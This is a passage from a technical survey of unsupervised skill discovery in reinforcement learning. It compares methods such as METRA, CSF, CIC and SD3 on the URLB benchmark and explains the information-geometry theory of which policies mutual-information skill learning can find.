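CSF also changes how the agent estimates future reward. METRA's critic network predicts this reward as a single number. Since the reward is always a dot product with z, the agent can instead predict the total movement on the map that will follow an action, with later steps discounted, and then take the dot product with z. This predicted vector is called the *successor features* of the action. If it is (30, 5) for one action and (20, 25) for another, the agent should choose the first action when z = (1, 0).

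The tests used METRA's five environments and Robobin, in which a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects. With ten seeds, CSF matched METRA's coverage in four of the six environments, covered more in Robobin, and covered less on the Quadruped. Results on later tasks were also mixed. When the agent had to reach a goal and stay there, CSF did better on the Ant but somewhat worse on the Quadruped, the Humanoid and the Kitchen. So a method whose map learns from mutual information can roughly match METRA, though it isn't clearly better.

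The number of dimensions of z complicates the comparison, because both methods were sensitive to it, CSF more so, and each used its own setting. On the Half Cheetah, for example, CSF used two continuous numbers for z, while METRA used 16 labels. Neither method gave stable results in a corridor task from MiniHack, a set of game-like environments. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the discrete actions, the random room layout or the agent's limited view.

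Coverage on the Ant also depends on details beyond the choice of mutual information. Zheng and colleagues varied ξ, the weight on the subtracted part of the bound when training φ, which is 1 in the plain bound. Values of 2, 5 and 10 improved coverage, while values of 1 or less hurt it, so CSF uses 5. Raising ξ above 1 still gives a lower bound on mutual information, because the subtracted part is never negative, but the bound is looser.

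The other test changed the form of the score v·z. One variant replaced the difference φ(s′) − φ(s) with a single network that takes both states and can output any vector. Two others scored distances with a Gaussian or a Laplacian function. All three performed very badly. The single network's failure makes sense, because without a difference the rewards no longer cancel over an episode. A robot could earn reward at every step by making small movements that the network can detect, without ever leaving its starting point.

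### What the dispute settles

The CSF experiments show that a good map does not require a Wasserstein distance, but they don't show that maximizing mutual information produces wide coverage. The policy rewarded with the full bound failed, and so did the network that could score transitions freely, even though its form restricts the bound less. The successful version needed a reward that adds up to displacement and has no penalty for length.

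Both successful methods, METRA and CSF, also reward distance, regardless of their theory. CSF's contrastive loss penalizes long steps on the map. If most steps are about equally short, two states can be far apart on the map only when it takes many steps to travel between them. CSF therefore approximates METRA's temporal distance, even though that distance doesn't appear explicitly in its objective.

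Poor coverage therefore had two causes that these experiments don't fully separate. Once skills are distinguishable, mutual information doesn't depend on the distance between them, and better optimization can't change that. The policy also maximizes a bound on mutual information rather than mutual information itself, and this bound can discourage early movement, which is an optimization problem. The tests that removed one ingredient at a time all used the Ant, so it's uncertain which ingredient matters most on other robots. The dispute makes little difference to someone choosing a method, because METRA and CSF give their policies the same reward.

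### Using the robot's symmetry

METRA has to learn to walk north, east, south and west separately, although the physics is the same in every direction for an Ant on an open floor. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds this symmetry into the networks. If the state and z both turn by 90 degrees, the policy's action turns with them, so when the robot learns to walk north, it also learns to walk east. The reward and the temporal distance are the same as in METRA.

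They offer a theorem to show that this restriction still allows an optimal solution. According to the theorem, if the environment, starting states, skill distribution and distance are all symmetric, at least one optimal solution of the Wasserstein dependency measure is symmetric too. The proof averages the rotated versions of an optimal solution, which are all equally good.

The theorem needs another condition, because averaging can erase the differences between skills. Suppose a robot with two skills starts in the middle of a corridor and takes one step left or right, and mirroring the corridor leaves the skill labels unchanged. A symmetric policy must then go left and right equally often under each label, so the final position doesn't depend on the skill and the measure is 0. A policy that goes left under one label and right under the other has a higher measure. The problem disappears if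 mirroring also swaps the labels. This counterexample doesn't apply to the Ant experiment, because z turns with the robot.

Chang and colleagues compared their method with METRA alone, using four seeds on the Ant and five on an image-based Quadruped. They again drew 48 skills at random and measured what share of the floor the skills visited. For the Ant, the floor was a square of 60 by 60 units. The symmetric method covered more of the floor with less experience on both robots. It also earned more reward when a meta-controller used the skills to reach goals, though that test used only three seeds for the Quadruped.

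Chang and colleagues changed METRA's original conditions in ways that suit the new method. They left the Ant's state unnormalized, since normalization can break the symmetry, but this choice made results vary more between runs. They also recoloured the Quadruped's floor to look the same when mirrored. The improvement is still plausible, because METRA's skills in their plots often differ only slightly in direction. But it depends on a person specifying the right symmetry in advance, and a furnished room has less symmetry than an open floor.

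## Do pretrained skills speed up learning a later task?

Wide-ranging skills are useful for a particular task only if they shorten training on it. Eysenbach and colleagues found that pretraining with DIAYN shortened training on three robots, and the papers on METRA and Contrastive Successor Features also include tests on later tasks. But each group chose its own tasks and learning algorithm, which makes the methods hard to compare. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, on which skill-learning methods did worse than methods that only explore. In a rerun a year later, agents pretrained with DIAYN scored slightly lower on average than agents with no pretraining.

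### Twelve tasks and 100,000 steps

The benchmark has three simulated robots with four tasks each. The Walker, a flat two-legged robot, has to stand, walk, run and flip. The Quadruped has to stand, walk, run and jump. The Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach four different positions.

An agent first trains on one robot for 2 million steps without a reward, then fine-tunes separately on each of that robot's tasks for 100,000 steps (100 episodes). Laskin and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds, two kinds of input (state variables and camera images) and four lengths of pretraining. They did roughly 8,000 runs across eight methods.

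Raw scores are not comparable across tasks, so the benchmark divides each score by that of an expert, an agent trained from scratch on the task's reward for 2 million steps. On the Walker's walking task, for example, the expert scores 971, and an agent without pretraining scores 748 after 100,000 steps, or 77% of the expert's score. A method solves the benchmark if its agents score close to 100%, which means nearly matching the expert with a twentieth of the rewarded steps.

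All eight methods use the same learning algorithm and differ only in their pretraining reward. They fall into three classes:

- Knowledge-based methods are curiosity methods. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) uses the error in predicting the next state. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses the error in predicting the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Disagreement trains five models and rewards the variance between their predictions.
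- Data-based methods are entropy methods. APT and ProtoRL both give a higher reward to a state that lies far from its nearest neighbours in the agent's experience.
- Competence-based methods learn skills. The benchmark includes DIAYN and two methods, SMM and APS, that combine mutual information with a reward for spreading out over many states.

### Behind on average, ahead on one robot

In the 2021 results, no method solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40% to 70% of the expert's score. An agent without pretraining could compete with most of the pretrained ones when the input was state variables. No skill-learning method had the highest average score on any task.

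Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, reran the eight methods with the benchmark's code and published a score for every task. Averaged by robot, and as a percentage of the expert's score, the results with state variables are:

| Pretraining | Class | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| ICM | knowledge | 59 | 20 | 49 | 43 |
| Disagreement | knowledge | 50 | 43 | 60 | 51 |
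| RND | knowledge | 69 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| APT | data | 73 | 78 | 45 | 66 |
| ProtoRL | data | 68 | 59 | 67 | 65 |
| SMM | competence | 71 | 11 | 21 | 35 |
| DIAYN | competence | 45 | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| APS | competence | 51 | 48 | 38 | 46 |

The three skill-learning methods averaged 42%, compared with 52% for the knowledge-based methods and about 65% for the data-based ones. But the classes overlap. ICM, a standard curiosity method in the knowledge-based class, did about as badly as DIAYN.

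DIAYN's average of 44% also combines very different results across robots. On the Quadruped, its pretraining raised the score from 28% to 71%, and on the jumping task it had the highest average of all eight methods (660, against 648 for APT, a gap well within the margin of error). On the Walker and the Jaco, it lowered the score on every task. Whether DIAYN's pretraining helps therefore depends heavily on the robot, and three robots are too few to say which result is typical.

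Longer pretraining did not reliably help either. Laskin and colleagues plotted 18 curves, one for each combination of class, robot and type of input, and in 9 of them the score stayed flat or fell as pretraining went on. On the Walker's walking task with camera images, the score was 141 without pretraining. With DIAYN pretraining, it was 138 after 100,000 steps, 125 after 500,000, 137 after 1 million and 132 after 2 million.

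### Too few skills?

Laskin and colleagues suggest that skill-learning methods did worse because their skill spaces were too small. A discriminator has to stay accurate, so researchers keep z simple. In the benchmark, DIAYN used 16 labels, SMM used four continuous numbers and APS used ten.

Laskin, Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid of 100 cells, where four skills can reach their maximum mutual information while visiting only four cells. Reaching the maximum with more skills requires visiting more cells, and with 100 skills the agent can reach it, at ln 100, only if every cell has its own skill.

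The argument is weaker for a robot with continuous states, because even 100 skills can be distinguishable in a small area if the robot holds still enough. A larger skill space makes this harder but not impossible.

### Episodes that end with a fall

The other part of the explanation is episode length. Eysenbach and colleagues used the Hopper from OpenAI Gym, where an episode ends when the robot falls. The benchmark uses the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls.

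Ending an episode when the robot falls gives the agent an incentive to stay up, as the Hopper test with a constant reward showed. It also keeps fallen robots out of the training data. A discriminator with 16 labels then has only upright postures and movements to tell apart, so all 16 skills go to behaviours that a later task might need. If the episode continues, a robot that falls after 50 steps spends the other 950 on the ground, where it can lie in many poses that are easy to hold and recognize. The rule for ending episodes therefore contains information about the task, even without an explicit reward for balance.

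The curiosity method in that Hopper test, ICM, scored lower than DIAYN in Gym but higher with fixed-length episodes. Laskin, Liu and colleagues conclude that ICM learned diverse behaviours in both settings, but the scores hardly support this. Each is a fraction of the best score any method achieved, which was about 1,000 in Gym but only 3 out of a possible 1,000 with fixed-length episodes. The experiment is good evidence that DIAYN depended on the termination rule, but almost no evidence that ICM can work without that rule.

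Falling also can't explain the whole pattern in the benchmark. The Jaco arm can't fall, yet DIAYN had its worst scores there. The Quadruped can fall, and its episodes have a fixed length too, but DIAYN did well on it. Laskin, Liu and colleagues found that DIAYN's skills on the Quadruped all froze in fixed poses. Even so, this pretraining gave the later tasks a better start than random weights.

Some of DIAYN's trouble may come from how the benchmark implements it. The shared learning algorithm, DDPG, trains a policy that outputs one action per state, then adds fixed-size noise to that action. It has no entropy bonus, so this version of DIAYN lacks the term meant to push skills apart. The agent also draws a new z every 50 steps instead of keeping one for the whole episode. These choices make the comparison between pretraining rewards cleaner, but the benchmark did not test DIAYN as published.

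Fine-tuning may also have lowered the skill learners' scores. The benchmark starts it from the pretrained policy and critic, and the critic has learned to predict the wrong reward. With 16 skills, a discount factor of 0.99 and a perfect discriminator, DIAYN's discounted pseudo-reward can total up to 277. The benchmark's tasks give at most 1 point per step, so no state can be worth more than 100. Eysenbach and colleagues found that reusing the critic helped anyway. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) found that it consistently hurt performance with a different type of agent. The paper also found that keeping the pretrained policy helped a great deal on the Quadruped but did harm on the Jaco, where the arm gets a reward only near its target and the pretrained behavior can move it away. DIAYN's scores follow the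 same pattern. But every method in the benchmark inherits a mismatched critic, so the mismatch can't by itself explain why the skill learners did worse than the others.

### Contrastive Intrinsic Control

Laskin, Liu and colleagues designed Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) to address the shortage of skills. Each skill z is a list of 64 numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To handle so many possible skills, CIC replaces DIAYN's classifier with a contrastive discriminator. One network turns z into a point in an embedding space, and another does the same with a transition (a pair of consecutive states). From a batch of 1,024 transitions, the networks learn to match each skill with the transition it produced.

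The pretraining reward is an estimate of how spread out the transitions are:

r = average of ln‖h − h′‖ over the nearest neighbours h′

where h is the embedding of the current transition. If the nearest neighbours are at a distance of 1 instead of 0.1, the reward is 2.3 higher, and going from 1 to 10 adds another 2.3. DIAYN's reward stops growing once the discriminator recognizes the skill, but this one has no such ceiling.

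During fine-tuning, the agent tries out skills on the task's reward for the first 4,000 steps, then trains the best one for the remaining 96,000.

CIC averaged 76% of the expert's score, ten percentage points more than APT, the best earlier method. Laskin, Liu and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of runs. By that measure, CIC scored 77%, ProtoRL 65% and APS, the best earlier skill learner, 43%.

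### Was it the skills or the exploration?

CIC looks like a success for skill learning, but its reward contains only the exploration term, H(S), of the mutual information H(S) − H(S|Z), with transitions in place of states. Laskin, Liu and colleagues tried four versions of the reward on the Walker and the Quadruped, with three seeds:

| Reward | Average share of the expert's score |
|---|---|
| Entropy only | 78% |
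| Entropy plus the discriminator's uncertainty | 77% |
| Entropy plus the similarity between skill and transition | 71% |
| Entropy plus the discriminator's score | 62% |

The version closest to the full mutual information did worst. The finished method therefore leaves the discriminator out of the reward and never rewards the policy for making its skill recognizable. METRA's policy also does better when part of its bound is left out.

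The discriminator still matters, because it shapes the embedding in which CIC measures distance. The agent's score on the Quadruped's standing task collapsed without contrastive training, and also when the discriminator's score was the only reward. However, this test covered one task with three seeds, and it compared the contrastive embedding with no representation learning.

APT is a better comparison because it rewards entropy in nearly the same way but has no skills. It also learns its embedding differently, by predicting how actions change the state. Laskin, Liu and colleagues describe CIC as essentially an APT agent with skills and a contrastive discriminator. APT scored 66%, against 49% without pretraining, so exploration without skills accounts for 17 of CIC's 27 points of improvement. The other ten come almost entirely from the Jaco arm, where CIC scored 74% and APT 45%. On the Quadruped,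 CIC did worse than APT (73% against 78%).

Those ten points could come from the skills or from the better embedding. CIC did poorly when z had fewer than about 10 numbers and best when it had 64, which suggests that the skills helped. But z is also used to train the embedding, so a longer z might help by improving the distances. Fine-tuning also makes little use of the large skill space, because the agent sets all 64 numbers to the same value and tries, for example, the 11 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An agent with CIC's embedding and a policy that ignores z would have separated the two explanations, but the published ablations don't include one.

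The choice of z affected scores on two Quadruped tasks before fine-tuning, so the skills were not all alike. But they were mostly chaotic, and walking and flipping appeared only under particular values of z.

### Near-expert scores without skills

Rajeswar and colleagues came close to solving the benchmark from camera images in 2022, using a world model instead of skills. Their agent, which builds on the earlier Dreamer agent, trains a network to predict the results of its actions, then trains its policy on episodes imagined by that network. During pretraining, the agent collects experience by pursuing a curiosity reward. During fine-tuning, it keeps the world model, discards the critic, and keeps the pretrained policy only for the Walker and the Quadruped. It also plans by comparing imagined sequences of actions before each step.

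Rajeswar and colleagues report a score of 93.59%, compared with 39% for Disagreement, the best image-based method in the original benchmark. The two percentages appear to be relative to different experts' scores. Dividing their agent's task scores by those of a Dreamer agent trained for 2 million steps gives 93.59%, while the 39% is consistent with dividing by the scores of the benchmark's own experts. Relative to the benchmark's experts, their agent averages about 95%, so the gap is slightly larger than they report.

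The intermediate results indicate where the improvement came from. Dreamer without pretraining scored 28%, while an existing method that pretrains a world model with a curiosity reward scored 77%. Better fine-tuning and planning raised this to 89%, and a different curiosity reward added the last five points. The knowledge that carried over to the later tasks was mainly about how the robot moves. In separate tests of which pretrained parts to keep, keeping the world model also helped most.

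DIAYN and APS were also tested with a world model. These skill learners did relatively well on the Jaco but fell behind on the Walker and the Quadruped, whereas DIAYN's scores with state variables were worst on the Jaco and best on the Quadruped. The ranking evidently depends on the agent being pretrained. Random actions also did well on the Jaco, so a good score there doesn't prove that the skills are useful.

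### Skill regions

A newer skill-learning method, SD3, comes from Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*. Instead of training a discriminator, SD3 estimates how often each skill visits a state and rewards skill z for states that the others rarely visit:

r = ln [λd(s|z) / (λd(s|z)p(z) + Σ d(s|z′)p(z′))]

Here d(s|z) is the density of skill z's visits to state s, and the sum runs over all the other skills. With λ = 1, the average of this reward equals the mutual information. A larger λ reduces the penalty for sharing a state. For two equally likely skills, a state that only one of them visits gives a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at any λ, while a state that both visit equally often gives 0 at λ = 1 and 0.29 at λ = 2. With the larger λ, a skill therefore loses less reward when it passes through another skill's states to reach new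 ones.

SD3 gives each skill a second reward for reaching states that are new to that skill, computed from the autoencoder that estimates the densities. For the simplified case of finitely many states, Xiao and colleagues derive that this reward is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of times the skill has visited the state.

They compared 13 methods on the benchmark with state variables and ten seeds. The interquartile means were:

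| Method | Share of the expert's score |
|---|---|
| SD3 | 77.4% |
| BeCL, another contrastive skill learner | 75.4% |
| CIC | 75.2% |
| APT | 67.7% |
| METRA | 61.0% |
| APS | 43.6% |

Skill learners now hold the top three places, so the 2021 verdict no longer applies to them as a group. But SD3's lead is small. It had the highest average on four of the 12 tasks, each time by less than the margin of error, and its 77% matches the score in CIC's own paper three years earlier. Reruns of the same method can differ by far more than two points. On the Quadruped's jumping task, APT's score fell from 648 in the 2022 comparison to 416 in this one, and DIAYN's fell from 660 to 498.

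METRA's modest result may partly reflect the budget. Its wide coverage in earlier experiments took much more interaction than 2 million steps.

As with CIC, SD3's good coverage came from a term that isn't part of mutual information, in this case a novelty reward. When Xiao and colleagues set the weight of that reward to zero in a maze, the skills were easy to tell apart but, like DIAYN's, left much of the maze unexplored. When they set it to twice their preferred value, the skills explored widely but ended up in scattered places.

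More surprisingly, it made little difference which skill the agent fine-tuned. SD3's main results use a skill chosen at random. Choosing the skill with the highest reward in the first 4,000 steps helped on three of the four Quadruped tasks and slightly hurt on the fourth. Using a meta-controller did worse than choosing at random, probably because 100,000 steps were too few to train it. The benefit therefore probably comes from what all the skills share, such as a network that can already coordinate the robot's legs. A single exploratory policy could provide that too.

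SD3 does seem less affected by noise. When Xiao and colleagues added random noise during pretraining, SD3 kept 86% of its normal score and CIC kept 72%, averaged over eight tasks with five seeds. Noise pushes neighbouring states apart, so an entropy reward rises as if the agent were exploring.

### The same robot, and 2 million free steps

In all these comparisons, the agent practises on the same robot and in the same surroundings as in the later test, and only the reward changes. Rajeswar and colleagues call this a main limitation of the benchmark and note that it makes the job easier for world models in particular. They also tested their own agent on walking tasks with delays, sensor noise and altered robots that it had not met in pretraining. The pretrained agent still beat one trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps, and with mild or medium changes to the Quadruped it beat one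 trained for 1 million. This is encouraging for pretraining in general, but the test covered only two tasks and included no skill-learning method.

The benchmark also doesn't count pretraining steps. Laskin and colleagues justify their definition of success by assuming unlimited interaction without a reward. If all steps count equally, pretraining isn't worthwhile for a single task, because the pretrained agent uses 2.1 million steps and still performs worse than an expert that used 2 million.

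Sharing one pretraining run across several tasks reduces the number of steps per task. For the four tasks of one robot, pretraining and fine-tuning take 2.4 million steps in total, while training four experts from scratch takes 8 million. But 2.4 million steps would also allow 600,000 steps of training from scratch on each task. The published tables give from-scratch scores only at 100,000 and 2 million steps, so we can't tell from them whether pretraining would score higher with the same total number of steps.

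Pretraining also relies indirectly on task rewards when they are used to choose its settings. Laskin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and kept those that performed best on the tasks, and the CIC paper reused these settings for the methods it compared with CIC. Anyone who pretrains a robot before the tasks exist can't choose settings this way.

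## What can be proved about the usefulness of a set of skills?

Benchmarks test pretrained skills on a dozen or so tasks, while a proof can cover every possible reward, but only for environments and learning procedures simple enough to analyse. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied an agent that maximizes mutual information exactly in an environment with finitely many states. They proved that its skills can leave out most of the policies that some later task would require, and that the average of the skills is the best starting point for learning an unknown task under an idealized model of learning.

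### Policies as points

Imagine an environment with three states and three buttons. Whatever state the agent is in, pressing a button sends it to a random next state with these probabilities:

| Button | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that always presses A spends 80% of its time in state 1 and 10% in each of the others. Its state occupancy is therefore (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Eysenbach and colleagues treat these numbers as coordinates, so every policy becomes a point. (They give later steps less weight, but the example ignores discounting and looks only at the long run.)

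An agent that presses A and B equally often has an occupancy of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), halfway between A and B. In general, if an agent can achieve two occupancies, it can achieve every point on the line between them. It could toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose which of the two policies to follow for that episode. A single policy can do the same without the coin if, in each state, it mixes the two policies' actions in proportion to the time each policy spends there.

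The achievable points therefore form a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat sides. In the example, the polytope is a triangle with corners at A, B and C. A deterministic policy picks one button for each state, so there are 3³ = 27 such policies. The three that always press the same button lie at the corners, and the other 24 lie on the edges or inside.

Suppose a later task has a reward r(s) that depends only on the state. The average reward per step is then

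Σ ρ(s) r(s)

where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s. This sum changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the polytope, so at least one corner always achieves the maximum. Conversely, every corner is the best point for some reward. An agent that wants to be ready for any reward thus needs one policy for each corner and no others. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for this set the *vertex discovery problem*.

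### Which corners the skills occupy

Mutual information has a geometric meaning in this picture. It is the average distance between the skills and their own average:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄)

Here ρ_z is the occupancy of skill z, ρ̄ is the average occupancy over all skills, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/q(s)]. Eysenbach and colleagues model skill learning as assigning a probability p(z) to every possible policy. The learned skills are the policies with probability above zero.

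If a skill lay inside the polytope, the agent could increase the mutual information by moving that skill's probability to the corners around it. All learned skills therefore lie at corners, and each is optimal for some reward. This guarantee is limited because the reward may be one that nobody would set. For example, lying still in one pose is optimal for a reward given only for that pose.

In the example, the agent maximizes mutual information by using A and B equally often. Their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and each lies 0.31 nats from it:

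D(A‖ρ̄) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.31

At the optimum, all skills in use are equally far from the average, and no achievable policy is further away. C is only 0.04 nats from the average, which is less than that distance, so it gets probability zero. An agent that used all three buttons equally often would lower its mutual information from 0.31 to 0.22 nats.

Now suppose a task gives a reward of 1 in state 3 and nothing elsewhere. Always pressing C earns 0.2 per step, while always pressing A or always pressing B earns 0.1. A meta-controller that switches between A and B also earns 0.1, even if it chooses again at every step, because both buttons lead to state 3 a tenth of the time. The two policies the agent has learned are optimal for other rewards but don't help with this task.

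### At most one skill per state

Barring coincidences, the agent learns at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, so the skills miss any corners beyond that number. The average occupancy has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because its coordinates must sum to 1. The common distance between the skills and the average is one more unknown, which makes |S| in total. Each skill adds an equation, since its distance from the average must equal the common distance. Once there are |S| skills, the equations determine all the unknowns, and a further skill would satisfy its equation only by coincidence.

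There can be far more corners than distinct skills. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, so there can be up to about a million corners but at most 10 distinct skills. Extra labels only produce copies of those skills. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that, in general, maximizing mutual information doesn't find all optimal policies, however many skills the agent is allowed.

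The actual gap depends on the environment. In the example, the buttons work the same way in every state, so there are only three corners despite 27 deterministic policies. On an open grid of 100 cells where the agent can stay in any cell, the best long-run policy for any reward is to go to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. That environment has 100 corners, and 100 skills that maximize mutual information occupy all of them.

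Less orderly environments come much closer to the upper limit. If each of 10 states has two actions with randomly chosen transition probabilities, 1,022 of the 1,024 deterministic policies are corners, and the skills cover at most 10 of them. In each state, the better action depends on which side of a hyperplane the vector of long-term state values lies. Only differences between values matter, so the space has nine dimensions, and the ten hyperplanes divide it into 2¹⁰ − 2 regions, one for each corner.

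Coincidences are not always rare either, because symmetry produces them. Suppose an environment has three states and six buttons, and each button reaches the states with a different ordering of the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). All six distributions lie 0.20 nats from the even distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so an agent can maximize mutual information by using all six buttons equally often, which gives it six skills for three states. It can reach the same maximum with only (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), because their average is also even. Maximizing mutual information therefore does not favor the larger set.

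The limit of one skill per state has little practical effect for a simulated robot. Dividing each of the Half Cheetah's 17 state variables into ten intervals gives 10¹⁷ states, while DIAYN used 50 skills. The objective's exclusion of policies close to the average matters more for robots, since a task might need those policies.

### The average as a starting point

The positive theorem concerns the skills' average occupancy ρ̄, which an agent gets by drawing a skill at random and running it. To state the theorem, imagine a game in three steps. The agent chooses a starting occupancy ρ. An adversary, who knows this choice, picks a reward. The agent then moves to a new occupancy ρ* and pays

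cost = [best achievable average reward − average reward at ρ*] + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The bracketed term is the *regret*, the reward the agent loses by not acting optimally. The other term is an adaptation penalty, which grows as the agent moves away from its starting occupancy. The agent chooses ρ* to minimize the total.

By the theorem, the starting occupancy with the lowest worst-case cost is the skills' average, and that cost equals the maximum mutual information. One can see why in a few steps:

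1. The agent can always move to the best occupancy for the chosen reward, ρ⁺. It then has no regret and pays D(ρ⁺‖ρ).
2. The adversary can rule out anything cheaper by choosing the reward r(s) = ln [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)]. With this reward, stopping short of ρ⁺ costs at least as much in regret as it saves in adaptation.
3. The worst-case cost is therefore the distance from the start to the furthest achievable point.
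4. The best start is the point whose furthest neighbour is as near as possible. A classic result in information theory shows that this point is the average of the skills that maximize mutual information.

The best start keeps the longest move as short as possible. In the three-button example, the average is 0.31 nats from both A and B, so the longest move is 0.31 nats. An agent that starts from A instead might have to move to B, which is 1.46 nats away.

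The theorem also makes the omission of C look less serious. C gets probability zero because it is close to the average. An agent that can adapt in the way the theorem assumes can move from the average to C for a penalty of 0.04, which removes a regret of 0.1 on the task that rewards state 3. The omission does much more harm to an agent that can only choose among its skills, because none of them is C.

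### Why the adaptation step is idealized

The adaptation cost measures how much the occupancy changes, which can be very different from how hard the change is to learn. Between the average and C, no state's share of time changes by more than 0.1, but the policy has to change completely, from never pressing C to pressing only C.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that the assumed adaptation is equivalent to one step of natural gradient descent on the state occupancy, meaning that the agent directly adjusts how much time it spends in each state. They call this procedure a very strong, hypothetical algorithm. A real agent can only adjust the weights of its network, and it has to explore to find out how they affect the states it visits. The theorem doesn't account for how much experience the agent must collect, which the benchmark's limit of 100,000 steps is meant to test.

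The cost also adds a reward to a number of nats, so the result depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward in state 3 is 1, the agent does best to move all the way from the average to C, but if it is 0.5, the agent does best to stop a little over halfway.

### How DIAYN differs from the model

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the state. They also cover rewards that depend on actions if the state includes the previous action. They assume that the agent maximizes the true mutual information, whereas DIAYN maximizes a lower bound on it, computed with a learned discriminator. None of the results establishes whether training reaches the optimum.

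Another assumption is that the skills can be any policies, as if each had its own network. DIAYN's skills share one network, which may not be able to represent every policy. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this could leave holes in the polytope or split it in two, and they do not settle how the number of skills would change.

DIAYN also rewards the entropy, or randomness, of a skill's actions. With any positive weight on entropy, a skill that would otherwise always press A does best by occasionally pressing the other buttons. It then lies slightly inside the triangle and is no longer exactly optimal for any reward that makes A the single best button.

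Finally, the model lets the agent choose p(z), while DIAYN keeps it fixed and uniform. The policy can reduce the effect of this restriction by assigning the same behaviour to several labels. With 50 equally likely labels, an agent in the three-button environment can use 25 for A and 25 for B, which reaches the maximum of 0.31 nats. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that a uniform distribution loses nothing if z is continuous, because the policy can then give each behaviour any share of the possible values.

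The agent can't divide three equally likely labels evenly between buttons A and B, but it still doesn't learn C, because using two labels for A and one for B gives 0.28 nats, while using one for each button gives 0.22. Sampling all labels equally often therefore doesn't ensure that their behaviours differ.

### Algorithms that find every corner

In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that solves the vertex discovery problem exactly. They ruled out two simple alternatives with small counterexamples. The first was to train a policy for each state-action pair. In an environment with three states and two actions, none of these policies was optimal for a reward function that rewards two of the states equally. The second was to include actions in the mutual information. This raises the limit on the number of skills, but in their example it still reached only three of six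 corners.

A year later, *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) introduced SFOLS, an algorithm that solves the problem although it was designed for a different purpose. It applies to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the value of a treasure and the time taken to reach it. SFOLS keeps a set of policies and searches for weights for which a better policy might exist. It trains an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats until no improvement is possible. The finished set contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. If each state counts as a feature of its own, the weights can describe any state-based reward, and the set covers every corner.

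In the three-button environment, an agent that already has A and B would consider a reward for state 3, train on it and find C. However, Alegre and colleagues warn that the number of weightings to check can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their experiments used two to four features, whereas vertex discovery needs one for every state. Their method is therefore more practical when it is known in advance that later rewards will depend on only a few features.

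Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, object that the regret theorem assumes an agent starts from the average of its skills, when in practice it usually fine-tunes one of them. They therefore measure the distance from the best occupancy for a task to the nearest skill, and take the largest such distance over all tasks. This worst-case distance can differ between sets of skills with the same mutual information. For example, if two of three skills are nearly alike, more of the polytope is far from any skill.

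To choose between such sets, Yang and colleagues measure how much information a state gives about whether the agent is running skill z or some other skill. They compute this for each skill and score the set by the lowest value. Under further assumptions, including a large state space, they show that raising the score could lower the worst-case cost.

The score is unsuitable for comparing sets of different sizes, though. In the environment with six buttons, the set of three skills scores 0.10 nats and the set of six scores 0.04, because each skill is harder to pick out among six. But the six skills occupy every corner, so their worst-case cost is 0, while that of the three skills is 0.21. (The theorems cover only sets with at most as many skills as states, so this doesn't contradict them.)

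The score doesn't help an agent find C in the three-button environment either, since it only ranks sets that already maximize mutual information. Yang and colleagues therefore also replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, as METRA does, but they apply it to whole state occupancies. One of their objectives maximizes the sum of the distances between all pairs of skills. This objective doesn't involve the average, so it has no rule excluding nearby corners.

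Still, it doesn't always find every corner. Suppose that moving one unit of probability between any two states counts as a distance of 1. A and B are then 0.7 apart, and C is 0.4 from each. With three skills, the distances between pairs add up to 1.5 if the agent uses all three buttons and 1.4 if it uses two copies of A and one of B, so it learns C. With four skills, the total is 2.8 for two copies each of A and B, but 2.6 for two copies of A and one each of B and C, so the agent drops C again.

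Their final algorithm, PWSEP, avoids such copies by learning skills one at a time. Each new skill maximizes its distance from the nearest mixture of the skills already learned:

max over z of [ min over λ of W(ρ_z, Σ λ_j ρ_j) ]

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the weights λ_j are non-negative and sum to 1. If the agent learns A first, the furthest button is B, at 0.7. The nearest mixture of A and B to C is their even average, at a distance of 0.1. C is therefore the next skill, and after that every achievable occupancy is a mixture of the three. Yang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all the corners with exactly one skill for each.

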